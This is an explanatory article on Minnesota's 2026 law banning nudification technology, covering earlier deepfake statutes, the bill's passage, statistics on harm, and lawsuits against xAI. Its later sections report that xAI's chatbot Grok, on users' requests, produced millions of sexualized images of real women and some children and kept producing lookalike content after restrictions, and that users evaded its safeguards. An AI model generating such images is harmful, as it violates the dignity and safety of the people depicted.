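# Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification technology: its provisions and origins

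## Nudification and the laws that came before

Minnesota Statutes section 325E.91 forbids owners of websites, apps and AI services from letting people use those services to make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. The legislature enacted it in 2026 as House File 1606, chapter 72 of that year's laws, and it took effect on August 1. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law has been on hold since October 2, 2026, when a federal appeals court granted a request from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, which is challenging the law on free-speech grounds.

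Earlier laws dealt mainly with people who spread such pictures and the platforms where the pictures appeared. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026) describes the Minnesota act as part of a shift toward restricting the tools themselves.

### How nudification works

Under the Minnesota law, to "nudify" means to alter or generate an image or video so that it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The law uses the definition of "intimate part" in the state's sexual-contact statute, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

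Nudification software makes up a body, because a photograph of a clothed person holds no record of the body under the clothes. Developers train an image model on very large numbers of pictures of people, and it learns patterns such as how skin and shadow usually look on a body of a certain build in a certain pose. Given a new photo, the model predicts a body that would fit the person and produces a picture with that body in place of the clothing. *Reducing the Risk of Image Nudification* (2025), a guide for people worried about this kind of abuse, describes the result as "entirely artificial".

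The limits of some tools are good evidence that the body in these images comes from the training pictures. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a study of the technologies behind the images, reports that a 2019 "undressing" app could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. The Children's Commissioner for England points to evidence that many such tools work only on female images for the same reason.

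Face-swapping is an older, related technique. In 2017, Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces on the real bodies of pornographic performers. The early face-swapping models required considerable technical expertise and produced uneven results. Now one photo and a few minutes are enough, as Ding and colleagues describe.

The invented body does little to protect the person shown, because viewers see her face and cannot tell that the body is not hers. The guide lists anxiety, depression, humiliation, bullying, and strained relationships at home and at work among the effects on victims, and it notes that anyone who holds such a picture can use it for blackmail. Victims also suffer from not knowing where the pictures are. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), one of three women who testified for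 the Minnesota bill, all targets of the same man, stopped going to work for that reason.

The usual umbrella term is nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning real or fake sexual or nude images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Ding and colleagues distinguish three forms of this abuse: creating the images, distributing them, and threatening to do either. They note that activists object to the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent. Sexual imagery of minors, including imagery made with AI, is called child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

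### Dedicated apps and general-purpose tools

A dedicated nudify app is a website or app whose main purpose is to turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. Ding and colleagues write that these services have grown into a trade worth many millions of dollars, and that customers need no technical knowledge and can start with a yearbook portrait or a social media post.

General-purpose image tools make or edit many kinds of pictures, and some users misuse them to nudify. One such tool, xAI's image generator Grok Imagine, is at the center of the Minnesota litigation. In December 2025, users of the social network X had Grok generate thousands of sexualized images of women and girls, many of which appeared in the comments under posts. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by *WIRED* that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to digitally strip women in photos down to bikinis.

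The two kinds of tool pose different problems for legislators. The public loses almost nothing when a dedicated app is shut down, since the app has hardly any other use. The maker of a general-purpose tool has to block one kind of picture while keeping the rest of the product working, and some users look for ways around the block. According to MPR News, xAI says that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, and the company has sued users it accuses of evading them.

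Some people need neither kind of service, because several developers have released image models that anyone can download and adapt. Ding and colleagues put the number of versions adapted for intimate imagery in the tens of thousands. A person who runs one of these at home may not need any company's involvement to produce a picture. The Minnesota law places its main duty on a "person who owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service (the provider), so how it applies depends on whether such a person exists and who it is.

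### Minnesota's 2023 deepfake statutes

Before 2026 Minnesota had two statutes on sexual deepfakes, one civil and one criminal, both in force since August 1, 2023. In its summary of the act that created them, the Minnesota House of Representatives noted that they closely resemble the state's "revenge porn" laws, which cover people who share private sexual images without consent. That origin helps explain why the deepfake statutes focus on sharing. The person in a real intimate photograph may well have agreed to the picture, so the wrong lies in showing it to others. The drafters kept that focus for fakes, although the person depicted has usually not agreed to the image at all.

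The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (2025) gives the full text of the civil statute, section 604.32. The statute lets a person sue anyone who disseminated a deepfake of her knowing that she did not consent to its public dissemination. The deepfake must realistically show her in a sexual act or show intimate parts as hers. This covers both face swaps, where those parts belong to someone else, and nudification, where they are artificially generated. She must also be identifiable, either from the deepfake or from personal details displayed with it, such as a name or a social media account. Her consent to the making of the deepfake is not a defense for someone who disseminated it knowing that she had not agreed to its public dissemination.

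A successful plaintiff can recover damages for her losses, including mental anguish, along with her legal costs and any profit the defendant made from spreading the deepfake. The court may also order the defendant to pay her a civil penalty of up to $100,000. Such penalties, which do not require a criminal conviction, normally go to the state. The time limit for suing does not start until she discovers that the deepfake was spread.

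The criminal counterpart is section 617.262, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*. It makes it a crime to intentionally disseminate such a deepfake when one knows, or reasonably should know, that the person shown did not consent. The civil statute requires actual knowledge, so the criminal standard is easier to meet on this point. The basic offense is a gross misdemeanor, the grade just below a felony. The maximum penalty rises to three years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both if any of several aggravating factors applies. One is posting the deepfake on a website, so the higher maximum covers much online dissemination. Others include intent to harass, intent to profit, and running a site or app for the purpose of disseminating the deepfake.

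Neither statute punishes making a deepfake, although the legislature's notice to the public was titled *New law criminalizes creating sex-related deep fake activity*. Neither requires a platform to remove anything on request, but a victim can ask a court for an injunction under the civil statute, and anyone who disobeys the order can be fined up to $1,000 a day.

Platforms also have some protection. The criminal statute exempts online services from liability based solely on content provided by another person. The civil statute leaves intact section 230 of title 47 of the US Code, a federal law that limits the liability of search engines and social media platforms for what third parties post (Davis and Pampuch, *Nudification technology*, 2026).

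### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Two years later, Congress passed a national law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It has criminal provisions for individuals and removal provisions for platforms.

The criminal part forbids anyone to use an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery". A forgery is an intimate image made with software, AI or other technical means that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. Where the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

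- she had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially what the forgery depicts;
- the content is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the forgery depicts a minor. In cases involving minors, prosecutors must show an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult in order to intimidate, extort or cause distress is a separate offense that carries up to 18 months.

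The removal requirement applies to "covered platforms", chiefly services open to the public that primarily provide a forum for what users post, and sites that regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images as part of their business. Email and broadband providers are not covered. The person depicted, or someone she authorizes, sends the platform a signed request that locates the image and includes a good-faith statement that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the requirement. The criminal provisions took effect at once, but platforms had a year to prepare, and the National Law Review (2026) reported that their obligations began on May 19, 2026. By then Minnesota had enacted its own ban.

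### When nobody shares the picture

Suppose a man copies a photo from the social media page of a woman he knows. He uses an online tool to turn it into several fake nudes, saves them on his phone and shows them to no one.

The victim of a nudified image may plausibly be someone the maker knows. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 sexually explicit AI fakes on the forum 4chan and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The study covers only images that were shared on the forum, so it does not measure how many stay on the phones of the men who made them.

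Neither Minnesota's civil statute nor its criminal statute applies to this man, because he has disseminated nothing. The criminal statute defines dissemination as publishing an image or distributing it to at least one person other than the one depicted, so he would not violate it even by sending the pictures to the woman herself.

The 2023 statutes give the woman at best an uncertain argument against the company whose tool he used. The company delivered the images to him, and on a literal reading that could count as distribution because he is someone other than the woman depicted. But in a civil suit she would have to prove that the company knew she had not consented to public dissemination, and a prosecutor would have to prove that it acted intentionally and at least should have known that she did not consent. That might be possible against an app marketed for undressing women, but a general-purpose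 service that handles requests automatically would have a stronger defense. Either company could also argue that the content came from its user and claim the legal protections for online services, which raises the question of whether a picture generated by a company's own model is someone else's content.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover the man either, since he has published nothing. Threatening to post the pictures to frighten or extort her would be a federal crime even if he never posted them, but he has made no threat. The company sent the file privately to one customer, which is hard to describe as knowingly publishing it. The removal duty does not help her, because it concerns images published on a platform, and she would have to know about an image before she could ask anyone to remove it. A social network with a built-in image generator must take down a reported fake from its public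 posts, but the act does not require it to stop the generator from making another.

All this applies to images of adult women. Federal law on CSAM prohibits making or possessing some AI-generated images of children, even if no one shares them. The Minnesota Attorney General mentions a federal prosecution of a Minnesota school district employee who photographed children in his care and used AI to turn the photos into sexual abuse images.

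Section 325E.91 closes part of the gap for adults by making the violation occur earlier. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* bars a provider from letting a user nudify an image with its service and from nudifying one for the user. In the example, the company would violate the law as soon as the tool produced the first picture, whatever the man did with it afterwards. The woman could sue the company, and the state attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The text does not require that the company knew of or intended the nudification, which suggests strict liability, meaning liability regardless of knowledge or intent.

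If the man made the pictures by hand in an editing program that demanded real skill, the prohibitions would not apply to that program. The technical skill exemption covers tools that require substantial individual skill and judgment from the user to nudify an image.

The man does not break the new law in either version, because it applies to those who provide, advertise or promote such services. Some other states make it a crime to create these images, but Ding and colleagues found that several of those laws do not make clear who counts as the creator when a person types the request and a company's model generates the image.

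## How the Minnesota bill was written and passed

The nudification bill began with a case in which the 2023 deepfake statutes were little help. In June 2024, a group of women in Minnesota learned that a man they trusted had used ordinary photographs of them from Facebook to make pornographic images and videos. Three of the women, Molly Kelley, Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley, backed a bill to ban the technology. The legislature considered the bill over two sessions and passed it in the second, under a new lead House sponsor.

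### The case behind the bill

Guistolise said the man had made fakes of more than 80 women besides her. Kelley described him as her husband's best friend of 20 years. Guistolise said he had once been a roommate of her and her husband, and that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. The Minnesota Attorney General's brief in the xAI case quotes from recordings of the women's testimony.

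The three women testified before the House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee on February 19, 2026. Kelley had been six months pregnant when she found out, and her doctors worried about her health. Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. She had to tell her employer's human resources staff about the images, and she expects to tell every future employer too, because she does not know where they are. Hurley missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify and notify the other women. She had never taken a nude photo of herself. According to the Minnesota House's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*, she also fears that a stranger could run a reverse image search on the fakes, find her workplace and turn up there.

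Hurley gave the images to her local police department and to the FBI. She told the committee that, as the law stood, "there is no path to justice for us." Both 2023 statutes apply only to people who disseminate a deepfake, so a case against the man would need evidence that he had shared the images. "The burden is on us to show dissemination of these images," Kelley said in MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban*, adding that victims sometimes do not have the evidence. The women also told legislators that the fakes would be online forever.

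Hurley objected that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act still allows people to create the images. The act became law in May 2025, so prosecutors could not have used it against anything the man published before then.

By contrast, William Michael Haslach, a Minnesota school district employee who made sexual images of children in his care, pleaded guilty to federal charges in May 2026. CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law* reports that investigators found more than 690 altered images of at least 91 children. The charges he admitted were for producing or attempting to produce such material, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he had shared it.

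### Two bills in 2025

Senator Erin Maye Quade of the Democratic–Farmer–Labor Party (DFL), Minnesota's branch of the Democrats, introduced the Senate version, SF 1119, on February 6, 2025. Zach Duckworth, a Republican, joined her as a co-author four days later. Representative Zack Stephenson, also of the DFL, introduced the matching House bill, HF 1606, on February 26.

The Senate bill moved first. The Judiciary and Public Safety Committee amended it and sent it to the Commerce and Consumer Protection Committee, which took it up on April 3. The Minnesota Senate's *Minutes* (2025) list it as the only bill at a meeting of about half an hour. At the end, the chair, Matt Klein, moved to lay the bill over, or set it aside for possible later action, and the minutes record no reason. The bill history in the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* has no further entry for more than a year.

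The House bill made less progress in 2025. It gained one co-author in March and then stayed in the House commerce committee for the rest of the year. Minnesota bills remain active for both years of a two-year legislature, so neither sponsor had to reintroduce their bill in 2026.

### The 2026 hearings

On February 17, 2026, Jessica Hanson, a DFL representative from Burnsville, became the bill's chief author, Minnesota's term for a lead sponsor. The hearing with the three women took place two days later. Hanson told the committee that nudification apps were available in nearly every app store and that legislators were "already arriving too late to this work". The testimony left no time for members to discuss the bill, so the committee postponed action on it.

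The House had 67 members from each party at the time, so a bill needed votes from both to pass. The commerce committee had a chair from each party. A Republican, Greg Davids, signed on as a co-author on February 25, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1606*. The commerce committee approved a rewritten bill on March 10 and sent it to the Judiciary Finance and Civil Law Committee, which heard it on March 26. Written evidence at that hearing included estimates of how many sexualized images users had made with a tool on a large social media site. The bill came out of the judiciary committee on April 7, ready for the House floor.

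### Why the sponsors regulated the tool

Hanson and Maye Quade put the duty on the provider. The women's case could also have led to a law that made it a crime to create such an image, since they knew who had made theirs and the police had copies.

Hanson's main reason was timing. She said the root of the problem was the creation of the content, and told CBS News that once such images are out, "there's really no bringing them back". A provider that blocks a request prevents the image from being made, at least on its own service, whereas prosecution happens after the image exists.

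Enforcement against individuals also depends on finding them. Material before the judiciary committee put the share of victims who do not know the perpetrator's identity at more than half, so the three women were unusual in knowing theirs. A company that offers a service to the public is often easier to identify than an anonymous customer, and one order against it can affect all its users in the state. (Some operators of dedicated apps hide their identity or work from abroad, which weakens this argument for exactly the services with the least claim to protection.)

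The users of nudification technology may also be children. Kelley testified that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a pornographic fake in the time it takes to walk between classes. A criminal law aimed at the people who make the images would therefore apply to some schoolchildren.

RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, argued that some products are harmful enough to outlaw. In a letter filed alongside one from Mohamed (2026), RAINN's policy counsel, Sandi Johnson, compared nudification technology to methamphetamine and child sex dolls. The comparison fits dedicated nudify apps much better than general-purpose image tools.

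The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported the bill. Munira Mohamed, a policy associate there, acknowledged that restrictions on AI images raise First Amendment problems and that courts were already hearing cases about them. She called the bill's approach "delicate" because it used civil penalties and targeted the owner of the website or software. In her view, this let the state deter nudification without "criminalizing individuals for what could be considered free speech". Her letter discusses the speech rights of people who make images, but not whether a company that runs an image generator could raise its own free-speech objection, as xAI did after the bill became law.

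Every version of the bill put the main duty on the provider of the technology, and none let a victim sue an ordinary user for making a fake. Some news reports made the sponsors' choice unclear. The House's account of the February hearing said the bill would prohibit "a user" from accessing the technology and would let victims sue the person who created the image.

### What changed in the text

The 2025 bill was about a page long. The final version is longer and narrower in several respects, though it covers some conduct the first version left out. Legislators also changed the list of body parts that count as intimate.

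| Provision | As introduced, February 2025 | As enacted, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the image comes about | Someone alters an existing image | Someone alters or generates an image |
| New exposure and realism | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
| Conduct by the provider | Letting a user nudify an image | Also nudifying an image for a user |
| Advertising | No rule | Nobody may advertise or promote a nudification service |
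| Tools that demand skill from the user | No exemption | Exempt |
| Who can sue | An individual injured by the violation | The individual depicted |
| Civil penalty for each access, download or use | At least $500,000 | At most $500,000 |
| Where the penalties go | No rule | Grants to services for crime victims |

Most of the changes that narrowed the bill came early, in the Senate's judiciary committee. As Maye Quade introduced it, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025) defined "nudify" in two parts joined by "or". Altering an image to reveal an intimate part was enough by itself, even if the result was crude and unconvincing or the person was unidentifiable. The Minnesota Legislature's amended text of April 2025 changed "or" to "and", so the image also had to be realistic and show an identifiable person.

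The same amendment changed the $500,000 penalty for each unlawful use from a minimum to a maximum. If a service had produced one fake of each of 80 women and a court counted each fake as one unlawful use, the first version would have required a penalty of at least $40 million, however small the company. Under the amended version, the court could impose at most $40 million and could choose a much lower figure.

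The committee also widened the bill. It added the word "generated" so that the bill covered models that produce a new picture instead of retouching an old one, and it barred providers from making the image themselves at a user's request. But it limited the whole prohibition to services that create, generate or edit images or videos. The House later dropped that limit.

House drafters had more trouble deciding how to treat ordinary editing software, which a skilled person can use to paint a nude body onto a photograph by hand. A draft amendment that the Minnesota House (2026) published for the February 19 hearing applied only when AI or another automated process had created the intimate part "without substantial human intervention". Eight days later, a second draft replaced that condition with the technical skill exemption, which remains in the law.

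The two approaches can give different results when a person spends hours refining a fake in a program that could have made one with a single click. Under the first draft, the provider could argue that the image involved substantial human intervention. Under the second, the test is whether the program requires skill from its user, and this one does not. The second draft also does not mention AI, so a provider cannot escape the ban merely by showing that its software uses another technique. The February drafts also added the ban on advertising and a clause leaving section 230 intact.

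The proposed change that would have helped providers most did not make it into the law. A draft amendment dated March 25, the day before the judiciary hearing, would have required a victim to send the provider written notice before suing, naming the service, identifying the content and stating what the victim wanted. If the provider disabled the nudification technology within ten days and took reasonable steps to prevent future violations, the victim could not have sued over the conduct in the notice.

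Such a rule would have helped a company that had tried to block nudification but missed a loophole. It would also have left the first victims of each loophole without compensation, because the provider could have waited for a complaint and then avoided damages by fixing the fault. The draft applied only to victims' lawsuits, so the attorney general could still have sought penalties. The April 7 version has no notice requirement. It added only a definition of "identifiable individual", which covers a person whom someone can identify from the image itself or from personal information displayed with it.

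### The House debate

The House debated the bill on April 23, 2026. Drew Roach, a Republican from Farmington, called the material people make with this technology "disgusting" and "vile" and said that victims deserved justice, but he opposed the bill. According to the Minnesota House's *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*, he argued that the bill would not stop people who know how to nudify an image themselves, and that it would target software and its manufacturers when the state should be pursuing the perpetrators "with the full force of the law".

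Hanson replied that the bill did address the root cause because it dealt with the creation of the images. She said that the state already goes after perpetrators but that "the law is not strong enough to catch a lot of them".

Roach's first complaint is accurate, since the bill does little about skilled editing by hand or models that people run at home. That limits what the ban can achieve, but is a weak reason to reject it if most abusers rely on easy tools. His second complaint is harder to dismiss. Hanson was right that existing law was too weak to catch many perpetrators, but legislators could have strengthened it by making it a crime to create nudified images, which might have given the police a case against a man like the one who targeted Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley. The legislature could have done this as well as banning the technology, and the bill left the 2023 statutes in place.

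The closer vote that day was on age checks for pornography sites. Ben Bakeberg, a Republican from Jordan, proposed an amendment requiring them on commercial websites where at least a third of the content is harmful to minors. He said the aim was to keep children away from adult content while respecting adults' privacy. Hanson said the amendment "muddies" a bill about images made without the victim's consent. The amendment failed on a party-line tie, which PolicyRisk's *Minnesota HF 1606* records as 67–67. The House then passed the bill 132–1, with Roach voting against it.

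### Senate passage and signature

Maye Quade's bill, SF 1119, had begun to move again in the Senate on April 20, and the House version, HF 1606, arrived there a week later. The Senate compares the two versions of a bill and continues with one. On April 28 it set SF 1119 aside and took up HF 1606, at first replacing the House's wording with its own. MinneSlate's *HF1606*, a list of actions drawn from the official records, shows that the Senate restored the House wording the next day, rejected another amendment 31–34, and then passed the bill 65–0. The two chambers had therefore approved the same text and had no differences to negotiate.

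The attorney general's brief gives two dates for when the legislature finished its work on the bill, May 4 and April 29. The *Journal of the Senate* (2026) places HF 1606 on the calendar for immediate debate on April 29, the day of the vote. The bill returned to the House on May 4.

The bill reached Governor Tim Walz on May 6, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, and he signed it on May 7. Walz said it put Minnesota "at the forefront of addressing the harms of AI". The legislature soon changed its provisions on grants for victims' services through another act of the same session, chapter 124, Davis and Pampuch note.

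The law applies only to claims that arise on or after August 1, 2026, so Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley cannot use it to sue over the images they discovered two years earlier.

Some legislators also wanted to punish the people who make the images, as Roach had urged. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026), posted on May 4, would have made it a crime to nudify an image of another person. A second bill, HF 5157, proposed felony penalties for some offenses. The House sent HF 5157 to the public safety committee on May 17, one day before the state constitution required the session to end.

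## Grok and the evidence of harm put before legislators

Between the Minnesota legislature's 2025 and 2026 sessions, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make so many sexualized images of real people that regulators in several countries opened investigations. Until then, supporters of the nudification bill had relied on figures, mostly from 2023 and 2024, about dedicated apps. In March 2026 they added an estimate of what Grok had produced.

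### What happened on X

Grok has a public account on X that people can write to like any other user. In late 2025 xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, began letting users ask the account to edit photos, including strangers' photos. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), users needed only a short request to have Grok put a woman in a bikini or remove her clothes. Grok posted the result publicly, so the woman and anyone else reading the replies could see it under her own photo.

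Demand for Grok's images jumped on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

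Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users. People asked Grok to undress them, put them in swimwear or pose them sexually, and some asked for the same edits to pictures of children. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes a swastika bikini added to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. Grok also added a bikini to an image of the body of Renée Good, whom a federal immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on January 7.

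X at first treated the problem as misconduct by users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. By then France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating, and AFP reported that several countries had banned Grok.

The company then restricted the feature in two steps. On January 8 (January 9 by some accounts), X limited Grok's image tools to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still undress people in images. On January 14 (the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), X stopped everyone from using Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

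Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits covered only X, so people could still make sexual content in private on Grok's separate app and website.

### The estimate of three million images

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. On January 22, 2026, it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

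The Center used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized and 101 (0.5%) as sexualized images of likely children. Each sampled image represented about 231 in the full set, so the Center estimated that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 sexualized images of likely children.

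Because the sample was large, the first number has a margin of sampling error of only about 30,000 images at the 95% confidence level. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 pictures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Sorting errors could matter more. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, puts the tool's F1 score at 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that were sexualized with the share of sexualized images that were flagged. With a score of 95%, the true total could be anywhere from 2.7 million, if the tool mostly raised false alarms, to 3.3 million, if it mostly missed images. People may have caught some of the errors, since South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a spokesperson for the Center describing the sample as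 "manually reviewed".

The bigger problem with the figure is how broadly the Center defined a sexualized image. It counted any photorealistic image that showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini fits that definition. The Center also did not examine users' prompts, so, as Engadget pointed out, its total includes both edited photos of real people and images Grok generated from written descriptions. The study therefore does not measure how many people Grok undressed without their consent.

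The New York Times made its own count, using data from a company that collects posts on X. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, and another classified those images as sexual or not. The newspaper then checked a selection by hand.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 29 to January 8 | December 31 to January 8 |
| All images by Grok | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
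| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 posted January 1 to 7 |
| What was counted | Sexualized images of men, women or children | Sexualized images of women |
| Share of all images | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The two totals look far apart mainly because the Times counted only women. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost 2 million of the Center's images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's figure. The agreement is useful because the Center is a campaigning group with a history of conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. (A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.)

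Conger and colleagues also compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 fake sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more than 40 times that number of images in nine days. The comparison is loose because it sets videos against still images, many of which showed people in swimwear.

Neither count used Minnesota's definition of "nudify", so neither gives the number of images that the law would have covered.

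Sandi Johnson of RAINN told the Minnesota House judiciary committee about the Center's study in written testimony on March 26, 2026, which accompanied RAINN's fact sheet *Support HF 1606*. She described a tool on "a prominent social media site" without naming Grok or X. She repeated the estimates of 3 million images and 23,000 of children, and accurately called them "photorealistic sexualized images". But she offered them as an example of the harm that nudification victims suffer, and did not mention that the study included swimwear and had no information on consent. A legislator could easily have taken all 3 million for fake nudes of real people.

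### Older figures on dedicated apps

Most of RAINN's other statistics were about dedicated nudify apps, and several were already old when legislators received them. *Support SF 1119* (2025), RAINN's one-page handout for senators from February 2025, reported that more than 24 million people had used such apps in a single month of 2023. The figure came from Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks. The March 2026 fact sheet repeated the figure, by then more than two years old, with the phrase "In one month alone" and no year.

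The 2026 fact sheet also reported that 16 nudify websites had received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, an average of about 2 million per site per month. This is good evidence of a large trade, but it does not measure how many people used the sites or how many pictures they made, since one customer may return many times and some visitors make nothing.

RAINN also told legislators that 96% of manipulated images in 2023 were nonconsensual, sexually explicit and of women. This cannot be true of all edited photographs, so it must refer to a narrower group, probably deepfakes. Montague (2025), writing to the Senate judiciary committee for RAINN, gave the same percentage without a year and cited a journal article from 2023, so that may be the year of the article rather than of the images.

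One of the old figures understated the problem. RAINN's fact sheet said that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US tipline for child sexual abuse material, had received over 4,700 reports of AI-generated material in 2023. The House already had a handout from the February 2026 hearing, quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's brief, that put such reports at more than 440,000 through June 2025, over 90 times as many.

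Part of that increase may come from better reporting. RAINN's 2025 handout said that over 70% of the 2023 reports came from traditional online platforms, not from the services used to make the images. According to the 2026 fact sheet, no platform offering a nudify app had reported anything to NCMEC as of March 2024. The 2023 count therefore probably missed a great deal. The reports also cover every kind of AI-generated abuse material, including images not made from a photo of a real child.

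RAINN's fact sheet also said that one in eight teenagers knew someone under 18 who had been targeted with a deepfake nude. This figure does not measure how many teenagers were victims, because many students at a school may know about the same case.

The findings about how the apps work supported the bill's approach better than the totals of visits did, because the bill targets providers, and providers decide how their apps work. RAINN cited a 2024 study, *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, which found that fewer than half of the apps asked whether the person in the photo had consented, and that half offered to put that person into a sexual scene.

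Newer evidence also supported Representative Hanson's remark that nearly every app store carried nudification apps. PetaPixel's *Minnesota Passes Landmark Bill to Ban AI Nudification Apps* (2026) mentions an investigation that found dozens in Apple's and Google's stores, although both companies' policies prohibit them.

None of these statistics was specific to Minnesota. The local evidence came from the three women who testified and from cases such as the school employee who altered photos of children in his care.

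### xAI's safeguards and the lawsuits

xAI's position is that it forbids users to nudify real people and bans those who try. In the complaint it filed when it sued to block the Minnesota law, the company listed its enforcement work for 2026 up to that point: 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC, and 244 arrests.

The attorney general uses the same numbers against xAI, arguing that they show a "flood" of illegal material that the company knows how to identify and has failed to stop. Both readings could be right, since a company can catch many offenders and still miss many others. The figures don't include how many abusive requests Grok refused and how many it carried out, which would settle the matter.

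xAI has also gone to court against users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the case as the first of its kind and notes that xAI was at the same time facing suits based on the opposite view of who is to blame. According to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, the images showed adults as well as children. Such a suit may deter other users, but it comes after the images exist.

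Victims have sued xAI in several courts. In a California class action that grew from three plaintiffs to five in July 2026, the plaintiffs allege that people used Grok to make child sexual abuse material from their photos. One plaintiff, a girl, says her stepfather made over 7,000 such images from a photo of her at age 11, and that they were then shared online. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), the complaint alleges that Grok was chosen because it was less restrictive than other tools. The plaintiffs are also suing Stability AI, alleging that it released an early version of its image model, Stable Diffusion, without adequate safeguards.

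Later that month two Arkansas families sued over images of their daughters, who are under 15. In August a Wyoming woman joined a suit against xAI. *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (Mullick, 2026) describes thousands of abusive images made from a photo of her as a child. A British member of parliament who had criticized Musk is suing over fake images of herself.

The plaintiff in another proposed class action claims that xAI fed Grok's abusive pictures back into its training data, which helped the system produce more of them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If she can prove that, xAI will find it harder to blame users alone.

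Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California ruled that a group of women could stay anonymous in their case because their fear of retaliation was reasonable.

Virginia and Oregon also sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, accusing them of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Another allegation is that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Neither case had been decided by December 2, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

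The attorney general's brief says that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses from legal claims, including those over Grok.

### Did Grok drive the law?

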